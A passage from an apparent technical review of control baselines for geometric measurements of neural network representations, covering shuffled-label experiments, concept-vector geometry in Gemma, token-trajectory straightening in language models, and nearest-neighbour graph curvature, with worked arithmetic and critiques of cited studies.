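Ansuini and colleagues ran the second experiment on MNIST with a small convolutional network, which still reached zero training error when the labels were shuffled. ID fell towards the output in the network trained on real labels, but in the one trained on shuffled labels it grew considerably in the second half of the network and almost reached its upper limit in the ten-unit output layer. They concluded that the usual fall in ID reflects learning that generalises, and that one could recognise a network trained on inconsistent labels, without a test set, by checking whether ID rises in the final layers.

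The result is about dimension more than curvature. A rising ID shows that the points spread in more directions locally, which can happen in a flat cloud as easily as in a curved one. In the output layer, a high ID also leaves less room for bending. A curve can bend within a plane because the plane has a second dimension, but a ten-dimensional cloud in a ten-dimensional layer has no extra dimension to bend into. Ansuini and colleagues based their argument for curvature on the gap between ID and PC-ID, but they report only ID for the shuffled labels.

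The two networks were also trained differently. The real-label network trained for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0004 without momentum. The shuffled-label network trained for 500 passes at 0.0005 with a momentum of 0.9, which makes steps about ten times larger when successive gradients point the same way. Together, these differences mean its weights could have moved roughly 30 times as far. Some difference is hard to avoid because memorising random labels takes longer, but one could train a second network on the real labels with the longer schedule. If its ID still fell towards the output, the shuffled labels would be the likely cause of the rise in the other network.

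Another experiment seems to contradict this one. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) trained a ResNet20 classifier on CIFAR-10 images with reshuffled labels and found that its class manifolds had a smaller dimension than with the real labels. But these manifolds consist of all possible input images that the network confidently assigns to a class. The paper estimates their dimension by intersecting them with random flat slices of image space. The larger the set, the fewer dimensions a slice typically needs to meet it. Both results can be true, because a memorising network can be confident about a smaller set of images while spreading out its activations for the images it receives.

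### What a memorising network still learns

A network trained on shuffled labels still learns some structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then retrained them on new images. The first stage sometimes helped because the networks had picked up properties of the images. The effect can be strong with data augmentation, where each image appears in many altered versions with the same random label. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that, with this augmentation, all but the last layers learned useful features and didn't fit the random labels at all.

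*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) similarly found that the early layers learn features that generalise and do not fit randomly labelled data, while memorisation begins abruptly in the final layers. An early layer that has the same curvature with real and shuffled labels may therefore have learned that curvature without using the labels, so an untrained network is the better baseline for that layer. Shuffled labels are most informative about the final layers, which is also where Ansuini and colleagues saw ID rise.

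*Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that perfectly memorise the same random labels predict the same labels for the training images but behave quite differently on new ones, depending on their initial weights. Researchers should therefore train several networks on shuffled labels, each from different initial weights, and say whether they measured the geometry on training images or on new ones.

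### Curvature with random labels

The closest result to a curvature measurement comes from *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021). Conceptual capacity measures how varied a network's slopes are across inputs, where the slope is the best linear approximation to the network near one input. A linear network has the same slope everywhere, so more variety means the function bends more. VGG16 and ResNet101 networks trained to zero error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had higher conceptual capacity with random labels than with real ones in every case.

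This supports the idea that memorising makes a network bend its inputs more. However, it describes the function from input to output, not the surface on which a hidden layer's activations lie. The baseline also depended on the images. For ResNet101, random labels gave a lower capacity on CIFAR-10 than on the simpler MNIST, perhaps because accidental patterns in the noisy backgrounds of CIFAR-10 images make memorising easier.

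Other work on memorisation measures the curvature of the loss, the number that training reduces. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) gave some images wrong labels and found high loss curvature around them. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes a result by Merullo and colleagues, who found that language models store memorised text in directions of low loss curvature. The two results are compatible, although they appear opposite, because the 2023 paper measures how the loss curves as the input changes, while Merullo and colleagues measure how it curves as the weights change. Neither measures the shape of a representation. The usual loss for classifiers is a curved function of the network's outputs, so it would have curvature even if every layer were linear.

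Kaufman and Azencot measured the curvature of representations with MAPC, comparing trained and untrained networks. They defined a gap, the rise in MAPC between the last two layers divided by the average MAPC over all layers, and found that it was larger in more accurate networks. In ResNet50, the gap was 14 with standard regularisation (which discourages overfitting) and 8 with none. In ResNet18, it grew during training as test accuracy improved. Adding a network trained on shuffled labels to the comparison would help to explain why the gap is larger in more accurate networks.

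The gap could reflect how well a network generalises or only how strongly it separates the training classes, since both usually improve together. Training on shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations, because a network that memorises the labels fits its training images perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones. A small gap in that network would favour the generalisation explanation, and a large gap would favour class separation.

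### Nonsense concepts

The best-known dispute over a control of this kind concerns the geometry of concepts in language models. In the disputed claim, a geometric pattern serves as evidence of a hierarchy, as a low δ does, though the claim isn't about curvature. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, one for each of its 256,000 tokens. The model compares its final hidden state with these vectors to predict the next token.

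They first whitened the vectors, rescaling the space so that the vectors have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. They then built a vector for each concept, roughly the average of the vectors for its words. The difference between a concept and its parent, such as mammal minus animal, was perpendicular to the parent. Sibling concepts such as mammal, bird and fish formed the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or tetrahedron.

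In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with meaningless categories. They made five lists of unrelated words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and treated the lists as siblings under a common parent. Both patterns appeared again. They also appeared for real animal categories when the researchers replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones.

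The polytopes are the easier pattern to explain. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the averages of a few word lists will almost never lie on one line or in one plane.

High dimensionality and whitening only partly explain why the differences between child and parent vectors are perpendicular to the parent. In 2,048 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine between them has a standard deviation of only 0.022. Whitening brings the word vectors closer to this state by removing their shared directions. But if the child and parent were unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, child minus parent would have a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, far from zero.

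Subtracting the parent from the child leaves a vector perpendicular to the parent because the child's words are also in the parent's list. Take six perpendicular vectors of length 1, one per word. Let the parent be the average of all six and the child the average of the first three. The child's dot product with the parent is 3 × (1/3 × 1/6) = 1/6, and the parent's dot product with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. The difference between the child and the parent therefore has a dot product of zero with the parent, whichever words are used.

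### The reply and the remaining problem

Kiho Park, the first author, agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and a new version of the paper added several. One of them gives each concept a random parent, which moves the cosine far from zero. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the original near-zero cosines. But by the arithmetic above, the same shift would occur with any parent that doesn't contain the child's words.

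A second baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words. Even after shuffling, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's stayed perpendicular to the parent's vector. Park and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the two concepts' word lists. They then computed every concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine between the difference and the parent fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the original ones. They conclude that the perpendicular pattern reflects meaning.

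Perpendicular word vectors would produce a drop of this size. For a parent with twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine is about −0.24, because the child's sample overlaps less with the parent's sample than the parent's sample does with itself. The original vectors don't show the drop because words in a real category partly point the same way, so 70% of them give nearly the same average as all of them.

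That shows the categories are real, but not that the model has arranged them in a hierarchy. Suppose we group mammals and furniture under an invented parent. If the two category vectors have equal length and the lists have the same number of words, the parent vector is half their sum, and mammal minus parent is half their difference. The sum and difference of two vectors of equal length are perpendicular, so this meaningless hierarchy would pass the 70% test too. Invented parents with real child categories would be a stricter control than lists of random words.

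Park also disputed an example from Golechha and colleagues, who had argued that sadness was perpendicular to the difference between sadness and joy, and that this should not happen for opposite emotions. According to Park, they made their plot without estimating a vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and that difference, so the two aren't perpendicular. The cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions, which makes sense because both lists contain emotion words.

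Two of the paper's other comparisons are better evidence. Park and colleagues built each concept vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, scaling the result so that 1 means full membership. The held-out words scored close to 1 with the original vectors and close to 0 with shuffled ones, so the original vectors generalize to words that weren't used to build them. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors in the original model but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. Overlapping word lists can't explain this similarity, because sibling concepts don't share words.

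Later work supports the hierarchy but explains it more simply. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near one another to predict that the first principal components will separate broad categories and later components finer ones. It finds this pattern in word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, and in large language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

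## Baselines for the curvature of token trajectories

Trajectory curvature depends on token order, so a baseline has to reproduce the relationship between successive vectors. Two correlations are enough to predict most of the curvature.

### Reference angles

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a layer's vectors for three successive tokens. The path takes the steps v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₂, and the trajectory curvature at the middle token is the angle θ between them:

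cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The turning angle θ is 0° where the path goes straight on and 180° where it doubles back, and researchers usually average it over a sentence. Halving every vector changes MAPC but not θ. However, θ does depend on how the points are spaced. A path around a circle turns by 10° per step if it takes 36 steps, and by 1° if it takes 360 steps around the same circle.

In a random walk, each step has its own random direction, so θ averages 90°. If the points themselves are independent, θ averages 120°. Three points form a triangle whose angles add up to 180°. Each point is equally likely to come second, so the triangle's angle at the second point averages 60°, and the path turns through the remaining 120°. Turns between independent points are sharper than in a random walk because a path that has just moved away from the centre tends to move back towards it.

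This argument holds for any distinct points in random order, whatever their dimension, anisotropy, clusters or outliers. If a researcher shuffles a sentence's vectors after the model has computed them, the angle will therefore average 120° over many shuffles. A value below 120° for the original order shows only that this order isn't random.

An outlier that always comes at the same position can lower the average turn. Trained transformers often give the first token of a text a far longer vector than the others. The step away from this outlier is huge and almost perpendicular to the next step, so the path's first turn is about 90°. For six otherwise independent points, the average of the four turns is then 112.5° instead of 120°, and for twelve points it is 117°. Leaving out the first token avoids the problem.

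### A formula based on two correlations

Let ρ₁ be the correlation between vectors one token apart and ρ₂ the correlation between vectors two tokens apart, pooled over all units after subtracting the mean. If we scale the vectors to have an average squared length of 1, the average squared length of a step is 2(1 − ρ₁). The dot product of two successive steps is

(x₂ − x₁) · (x₃ − x₂) = x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ − x₁·x₃ − x₂·x₂

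which averages 2ρ₁ − ρ₂ − 1. Dividing this by the squared step length gives

cos θ ≈ (2ρ₁ − 1 − ρ₂) / (2(1 − ρ₁))

For example, suppose each vector is half the previous one plus independent noise, so that ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.25. Then cos θ = −0.25, and θ is about 104°. The table gives the angle for this and other sequences.

| Sequence | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent points | 0 | 0 | 120° |
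| Independent points plus a vector shared by the whole sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 120° |
| Half the previous point plus noise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 104° |
| Averages of two neighbouring independent points | 0.5 | 0 | 90° |
| The same averaging applied twice | 0.67 | 0.17 | 76° |

Three of these sequences have the same ρ₁ but different angles, so ρ₁ alone doesn't determine the angle. Adding the same vector to every point doesn't change the angles, because it cancels when we subtract one point from the next. Averaging neighbouring points lowers the angle, and averaging again lowers it further, even though the original points are independent and later ones can't be predicted from earlier ones.

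In a cloud with a large PR, step lengths and dot products stay close to their averages, so nearly every angle is close to the formula's value. For a Gaussian process in which every direction has the same ρ₁ and ρ₂, the average angle matches the formula exactly, for any number of dimensions and any anisotropy. The proof uses a random plane through the origin, which separates two steps with probability θ/180°. The components of the steps perpendicular to the plane are Gaussian with correlation c, where c is the right-hand side of the formula, so they have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/180°. The average θ is therefore arccos(c).

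*Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also found, in simulations, that the average angle did not depend on the number of dimensions. Each point in the simulated paths was a fixed fraction of the previous point plus noise. As the fraction rose from 0 to 1, the average angle fell from 120° to 90°.

To keep these correlations, we can apply the mixing method for static Gaussian surrogates to whole sentence paths instead of single points. We mix many sentences with the same number of tokens, using the same weights at every token position. The surrogate paths then have exactly the same covariance between every pair of positions as the real paths. They therefore have the same average squared step length and the same average dot product between steps. Their average angle is also nearly the same, though it can differ if the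 real step lengths vary a lot.

A low average angle is evidence that the sequence is smooth, meaning the representation changes gradually from token to token. It doesn't show whether the real vectors lie on a curved surface, because this surrogate contains no such surface.

### Straightening in vision

Interest in these angles comes from vision research. A video traces a path through a space with one axis per pixel, and the path usually bends sharply even when the scene changes simply. The temporal straightening hypothesis holds that the visual system turns this path into a straighter one, which makes the next moment easier to predict by extending the line. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this in macaques in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, after finding a straightening of roughly 30° in human perception.

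Noise is a serious problem for such measurements. Suppose the true path is perfectly straight, with steps of length L, and each measured point has an independent error with mean squared length N. The error in the middle point lengthens one step and shortens the next, which lowers their average dot product from L² to L² − N. The average squared length of a step rises to L² + 2N, so

cos θ ≈ (L² − N) / (L² + 2N)

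If N is a tenth of L², the straight path appears to turn by 41° at every point. If N equals L², it appears to turn by 90°, and as N grows further the angle approaches 120°. Two brain areas that differ only in noise can therefore appear to differ in straightness.

The group's earlier experiments on people show how large the bias can be. One set of videos faded steadily from one picture to another, which makes a straight path in pixel space. The median estimated curvature of people's perception was 53°. For simulated observers whose internal path was straight, the same method gave a median of 29°, so more than half of the apparent curvature could have come from estimation error.

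For each macaque recording, Hénaff and colleagues simulated a matching population of neurons, except that its path kept the curvature of the video in pixel space. They subtracted the average curvature estimated for this null model from the estimate for the real neurons and called the difference relative curvature. In one recording, the path turned by 83° in pixel space and 19° in the neurons. The null model averaged 88°, so the relative curvature was −69°. Over 127 recordings of natural videos, the median was −9.9°, and 23 recordings were significantly straighter than their null models. For the artificial fades, the median was +24.4°, which is evidence that the neurons don't straighten every sequence.

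The researchers also showed the frames in random order, separated by blank screens, and put the responses back in order afterwards, so the neurons couldn't produce a smoother path by carrying over activity from the previous frame. This is hard to copy in a language model. In a transformer, each token's vector contains information from earlier tokens, so carry-over is part of what the angle measures.

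### Straightening in language models

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) applied the idea to text in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. They ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT2-XL (48 layers, 1,600 units per layer). The average angle fell from about 120° in the input layer to about 110° in the middle layers, then rose again for some sentences. They also drew independent Gaussian points in 1,600 dimensions and got 119.99°, as expected from the triangle argument. In an untrained GPT2-XL, the angle showed no systematic change across layers.

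Straightening depended on the amount of training data and on model size. A small GPT-2 trained on 1 million words behaved almost like an untrained model. Training on 10 million words produced more straightening, and 100 million more still. With 1 billion words, the drop in angle from the first layer was no larger than with 100 million, although the angles were lower. Among five models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the larger ones straightened more.

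The trained–untrained comparison shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the drop, but training could produce it by teaching the model to mix neighbouring tokens. If each vector is an independent vector plus a quarter of the previous token's independent vector, the formula gives 110°, about the value in GPT2-XL's middle layers. An untrained network may not show this effect because its attention usually spreads almost evenly over all earlier tokens. The average it adds to each vector hardly changes from one token to the next, so it mostly cancels when consecutive vectors are subtracted.

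Hosseini and Fedorenko's own tests fit this explanation. When they disabled parts of GPT2-XL one at a time, disabling attention in early layers reduced straightening the most. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. They acknowledge that predicting text may favour straight paths only indirectly, because the context in language changes slowly, and suggest training models on artificial data in which the useful context varies in length.

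Straightening also occurs without training on the next token. Hosseini and Fedorenko found it in the later layers of BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* reports it in image networks trained to resist noise, even though their training used only still pictures. These networks process each frame separately, so the straightening can't come from mixing frames. A plausible reason is that they suppress changes specific to single frames, which would lower N in the noise formula.

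### Does a straighter path help prediction?

Linear extrapolation, which straight paths are hypothesized to make possible, doesn't work at the angles found in language models. If all steps have length L and the angle between consecutive steps is θ, predicting the next point by repeating the last step gives a mean squared error of 2(1 − cos θ)L². At 110° this is 2.7L², whereas predicting no movement gives L². Repeating the last step is the better guess only when θ is below 60°.

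A predictor could instead learn the best multiple of the last step to add. That multiple is cos θ, which is negative above 90°. Adding it removes a fraction cos²θ of the squared error, which is 25% at 120°, 12% at 110° and zero at 90°. The last step therefore becomes less useful for predicting the next one as a path straightens from 120° to 90°. In a smoother sequence, the guess that the next vector will be near the current one becomes more accurate.

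*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports a compatible result. At the layer used for prediction, the direction of one step hardly carried over to the next, and the paper concludes that the model doesn't use the trajectory for its own processing. The trajectory still helped predict how hard people find each word.

Two of Hosseini and Fedorenko's other experiments connect straightness with predictability. They gave GPT2-XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and let it generate seven more. From about layer 7, the generated sentences had straighter paths than the human ones, with the largest difference around layer 20. In the middle layers, sentences with less surprising words also had straighter paths, but the correlation was weak. Both results are consistent with extrapolation, but also with predictable text producing smoother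 representations.

### Shuffled tokens and other baselines

When the tokens are shuffled before the model reads them, the model processes the scrambled text, so the curvature isn't automatically 120° as it is when the vectors are shuffled afterwards. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* used token shuffling as a control for Gemma-2-27B. Straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 with natural text and was much weaker with shuffled text.

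The order of the text therefore matters, but not necessarily because of prediction. Shuffling also separates words that belong together and the pieces of single words, so neighbouring tokens have less in common. Shuffling whole sentences would keep these local relationships but disrupt the wider context. Reversing the token order would keep the same tokens next to each other but make the grammar unfamiliar.

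Shuffling also scatters punctuation. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026, *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*) found that in Qwen3-4B the angle rises just before the end of a sentence, reaches its minimum at the final word and then recovers. Two texts can therefore have different average angles because their sentences differ in length. A fair comparison would match sentence positions or leave out the words around each boundary.

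| Baseline | What it keeps | What a lower angle in the real data shows |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors shuffled after processing | the vectors themselves | the order of the vectors isn't random |
| Tokens shuffled before processing | the trained weights and the tokens | straightening depends on ordered text |
| Untrained network | the architecture and the text | straightening depends on training |
| Surrogate with matched autocovariance | the average path and the correlations between positions | smoothness alone doesn't explain the angle |

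Token shuffling and untrained networks help identify what makes a path smooth. Only the matched surrogate tests whether there is anything besides smoothness to explain. A researcher who wants to claim more than smoothness needs the matched surrogate, even if the other two comparisons show large differences.

### Learning a map from context

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* also tested whether paths straighten as a model learns from its prompt. The researchers placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave Gemma random walks between neighbouring words. With up to 1,024 tokens of context, the model learned which words were neighbours, and its paths over new five-token walks became straighter. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words.

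The average angle between successive steps can fall without any extrapolation. Away from the edges of the grid, the direction of a random walk's next move is independent of its last one, so no model can extrapolate it. If the words' vectors started out unrelated and the model arranged them like the grid as it read the prompt, the average angle would fall from about 120° towards the 90° of a random walk, because words that are neighbours on the grid would now have nearby vectors.

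The researchers checked the result with Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. However, they first scaled every step to length 1. Two such steps whose directions differ by an angle θ always give a Menger curvature of 2 sin(θ/2), so this is the same measurement on a different scale. Their other checks add more information, showing that with long contexts the paths had a lower PR and more of their variance along one direction.

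Straightening didn't accompany learning in every task. In prompts with eight worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, the paths through the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter. The paths through the answers showed no significant change (p = 0.72), even though the analysis included only correct answers. In a set of riddles, the paths through the answers became less straight as the number of examples rose from one to eight. The researchers conclude that models use different strategies for different tasks. The formatting result also fits the simpler explanation that repeated text produces smoother representations.

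### Curvature and next-token entropy

Next-token entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible tokens. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* averaged the last three angles before each token and used that average to predict entropy in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, where curvature explained roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. At the straightest layers, curvature predicted entropy better than vector length or step length did. It also improved predictions based on how common each token is.

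These controls don't include ρ₁ and ρ₂, and correlations can't show whether curvature affects entropy, so the researchers changed the vectors directly. They nudged a token's vector in a middle layer by a fifth of the length of the next step, 300 times per token, and recorded the changes in curvature and entropy. When the nudges lay in the plane of the two most recent steps, increases in curvature reliably went with increases in entropy. Nudges in random directions, or along the directions in which activations vary most, showed no reliable relationship.

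This is good evidence that the directions of recent movement matter, but weaker evidence about the angle itself, because a nudge in that plane also changes the length of the last step and the balance between recent and older information in the vector. In late layers of Pythia, the relationship reversed, and the nudges scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

In the most direct test, the researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on 100 million tokens with a loss penalty on the average angle in layers 7 and 8. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0 to 0.01. They trained other models with the opposite term, which rewarded sharper turns, or with no extra term. Each condition had three models with different random seeds.

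The penalty lowered the angle in the middle layers, and the reward raised it. On all three test collections, the straighter models had lower entropy than the baseline models, and on two of the three the more curved models had higher entropy. The researchers describe the differences as small. Validation loss was similar in all conditions, so the straighter models' predictions were more certain but no better. Adding the term at other layers consistently raised validation loss.

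Surrogates and untrained networks cannot replace such an intervention, because they only help to interpret a measurement, whereas the penalty changes how the model develops. But the researchers weakened the entropy comparison by using only sentences whose curvature had fallen in the penalised models and risen in the rewarded ones. Even without a penalty, two models with different seeds will differ in curvature from sentence to sentence. Because curvature and entropy are correlated, choosing sentences on which one model's trajectories are straighter will tend to favour sentences on which its entropy is lower. Applying the same selection to baseline models with different seeds would show how much of the effect comes from the selection. Reporting entropy for all sentences would avoid the problem.

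The penalty can also lower the angle by making successive vectors more alike, so the experiment can't distinguish an effect of straightness from an effect of smoothness. Training more models with a penalty that raises ρ₁ but leaves the angle unchanged could help separate the two.

### Curvature and brain alignment

In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether straighter layers better predict brain activity. They used 19 training checkpoints from each of four Pythia models and brain scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. At every layer, they fitted a linear model to predict the scans from the activations and scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

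In the largest model, Pythia-1B, the correlation between average curvature and this score across checkpoints was stronger than −0.91 in every language region but one, where it was −0.71. These figures are hard to interpret because training lowers curvature and raises the score, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated across checkpoints, whether or not they are connected.

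Liu and colleagues therefore controlled for the logarithm of the training step and for fixed differences between layers, and restricted this analysis to the group of layers with low curvature and low entropy (here a measure of how widely a layer's activations spread across directions). In Pythia-1B, an increase of one standard deviation in curvature went with a median decrease of about a third of a standard deviation in the score. The relationship was significant in four of six comparisons (five regions and their network average). In the model with 410 million parameters, the median decrease was 0.15 and one comparison was significant. The relationship did not hold in the two smaller models, which had positive medians.

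The control for training is only partial because a logarithmic trend can't capture sudden changes, and the researchers found an abrupt change in one region's results at step 512. If curvature and the brain score both change quickly during the same period, curvature may still predict the score after the adjustment, even if the two aren't directly connected. A separate term for each checkpoint would remove every change that the layers share and test whether the layers that straighten most also improve most.

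Liu and colleagues suggest that smoother representations help models process language as the brain does. The average angle mainly measures smoothness, so ρ₁ and ρ₂ should predict the brain scores about as well as curvature does. If adding curvature to a regression that already includes both correlations improved the prediction, the shape of the path would matter beyond its smoothness.

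## Baselines for the curvature of nearest-neighbour graphs

Graph curvature depends only on which points are close together, not on token order or most distances. In its usual form, it can be strongly negative for points scattered at random in flat space, so a negative value alone isn't evidence of hyperbolic geometry.

### From points to edges

Researchers usually compute the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of a point cloud as follows.

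1. Choose a number k and link each point to its k nearest neighbours. A common rule keeps a link if either point lists the other, so some points end up with more than k neighbours.
2. Define the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them.
3. For two linked points x and y, spread one unit of sand evenly over x's neighbours. Find the cheapest way to move it so that it lies evenly over y's neighbours. Moving an amount of sand costs the amount times the number of links it crosses, and the lowest total cost is W₁.
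4. Compute κ(x,y) = 1 − W₁/d(x,y), where d(x,y) is 1 for linked points.

κ is zero if the sand travels one link on average, positive if it travels less, and negative if it travels more.

Suppose x and y each have ten neighbours, including each other, and share the other nine. Nine tenths of the probability mass is already in place, and the remaining tenth has to move one link from y to x, so W₁ = 0.1 and κ = 0.9.

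Now suppose that x and y still have ten neighbours each but share none, and that no short detours connect the two groups of neighbours. The sand on y moves one link to one of y's other neighbours, and the sand on one of x's other neighbours moves one link to x. The remaining 0.8 must travel three links, through x and y. The total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.6, so κ = −1.6.

Jost and Liu (2011), in *Ollivier's Ricci curvature, local clustering and curvature dimension inequalities on graphs*, prove that every edge of a tree whose ends both have at least two neighbours has

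κ = −2(1 − 1/d_x − 1/d_y)

where d_x and d_y are the numbers of neighbours. With ten each, this gives −1.6, the lowest value possible for an edge between two such points.

Only cycles of three, four or five links affect κ. A graph whose shortest cycle has six links gets the same values as a tree, even if it has no root, levels or branches. Triangles affect κ most. If x and y have ten neighbours each and share T of them, κ is at most T/10 and, for T up to 8, at least −1.6 + 0.3T.

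Squares can raise κ even where there are no triangles. In a regular square grid, each neighbour of x is one link from a matching neighbour of y, so κ is zero. The survey *Finding the Cores of Higher Graphs Using Geometric and Topological Means* (2025) therefore interprets the sign of κ as showing whether part of a graph is more or less connected than a grid.

### Negative values from flat data

Random points in flat space are irregularly spaced, and the number of neighbours they share depends on the dimension. In *Random Geometric Graphs*, Dall and Christensen scatter points uniformly at random and link every pair closer than a fixed radius. They derive the probability that two neighbours of a point are also neighbours of each other. This probability depends only on the dimension, not on the number of points or links, and falls exponentially as the dimension rises.

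The table applies their formula to an edge between two points with ten neighbours each. The last column gives approximate limits on the average κ, from Jost and Liu's bounds.

| Dimensions | Probability | Shared neighbours, out of nine | Average κ lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 5.3 | −0.02 and 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.1 | −1.27 and 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −1.54 and 0.02 |

Squares and pentagons keep the average above the lower limit, but they also become rare. *Continuum percolation of polydisperse hyperspheres in infinite dimensions* (2015) shows that such graphs become locally tree-like as the dimension grows. With ten neighbours per point, κ therefore approaches −1.6, even though the space is flat and the points have no hierarchy.

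Raising k usually raises κ, because the number of possible squares grows faster than the number of neighbours, while the fraction of shared neighbours stays the same in an evenly spread cloud. If x and y each have ten neighbours, at most 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of their other neighbours could close a square. With forty neighbours each, the maximum is 39 × 39 = 1,521. When k is one less than the number of points, every point is linked to every other, and κ is the same on every edge whatever the data (998/999 for 1,000 points).

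Very small values of k complicate this because they also raise the lowest possible κ. An edge between two points with three neighbours each can't have a κ below −0.67.

Researchers have no obvious way to choose the neighbourhood size k. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025), which measures Ricci curvature on graphs of network features, acknowledges that small neighbourhoods are sensitive to noise and may disconnect the graph, while large ones smooth over local structure. Its main result, a link between local curvature and whether a region expands or contracts from layer to layer, weakened when k rose above about 5%.

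### Hubs

In a high-dimensional cloud, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Nearly all distances in such a cloud are similar, so a point slightly closer to the centre can be the nearest neighbour of a large part of the cloud. Other points, called antihubs, are not among the nearest neighbours of any point. *GICDM* (2026) reports that both effects grow with dimension in standard Gaussian data.

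*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measures hubs by counting how many neighbour lists each point appears on and computing the skewness of these counts. Skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric and large if a few points have very high counts. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), skewness rose from −0.10 to 2.32 and then 11.62 as the dimension of Gaussian data increased. Scaling every vector to unit length reduced the last figure to 0.37, since no point is then closer to the centre than any other.

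Hubs can raise or lower κ. For an edge between a hub with 200 neighbours and an ordinary point with ten, κ is −1.79 if there are no short cycles. Such an edge can't have clearly positive curvature in any geometry. Even if the hub is linked to all the ordinary point's other neighbours, κ can't exceed 9/200, or 0.045, because most of the probability mass still has to spread over the hub's other neighbours.

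A hub can make the curvature of edges between ordinary points less negative, because it provides a shortcut. In the earlier example with κ = −1.6, suppose that x and y share one of their ten neighbours, a hub linked to every point. The sand on the hub stays where it is, and the longest journeys take two links instead of three. W₁ falls to 1.6 and κ rises to −0.6.

| Change | Usual effect on κ |
|---|---|
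| Higher local dimension | lower, because neighbours share fewer neighbours |
| Smaller k | lower, until the lowest possible value starts to rise |
| k close to the number of points | close to 1 |
| More hubs | close to zero or negative on edges that touch a hub, higher on some others |
| Tight clusters | higher inside clusters, lower on links between them |

The same concern applies to other neighbour-based methods. For instance, a reviewer asked Ansuini and colleagues to check for hubs in the neighbour lists they used to estimate intrinsic dimension.

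### Token embeddings in HELM

The HELM paper uses graph curvature to argue that language models need hyperbolic geometry. He et al. ran 1,000 text samples from RedPajama, an open training dataset, through popular decoder-only language models, which predict text one token at a time. They linked the final-layer vectors in nearest-neighbour graphs and computed κ from each point's immediate neighbours, treating all links as equally long. They plotted the distributions of the values, which were mostly negative but varied widely.

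Their description of the measurement doesn't give k or include a random baseline. It also defines κ for pairs of tokens without explaining how they obtained a value for each token. They could have averaged κ over each token's edges, an approach Jost and Liu consider. Without k and a flat comparison, readers can't tell whether the values are lower than those of a flat cloud.

He and colleagues infer hierarchy from the negative sign and take the wide range to suggest that no single curvature fits all tokens. But flat random data can also give mostly negative values, and unequal numbers of neighbours make those values vary. In the examples above, κ ranges from −1.79 to −0.6 without any curved surface.

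The wide range led them to build a model whose components, called experts, work in hyperbolic spaces of different curvature. With 120 million parameters, this model averaged 24.2% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. A version in which every expert had a curvature of −1 averaged 23.7%, and a comparable flat model averaged 22.8%. Random guessing would score about 24%, since one benchmark has five options per question and the others generally have four. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the embeddings are hyperbolic.

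### When graph curvature approximates surface curvature

Under suitable conditions, graph curvature does approach the curvature of the surface from which the points come. Van der Hoorn, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Ollivier-Ricci curvature convergence in random geometric graphs*, proved the first result of this kind. They scatter points evenly over a D-dimensional surface, link all pairs within a radius ε, and give each link its true length along the surface. They then spread the sand over all points within a radius δ of x and of y, which are themselves δ apart. As the number of points n grows and both radii shrink slowly enough,

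κ/δ² → Ric/(2(D + 2))

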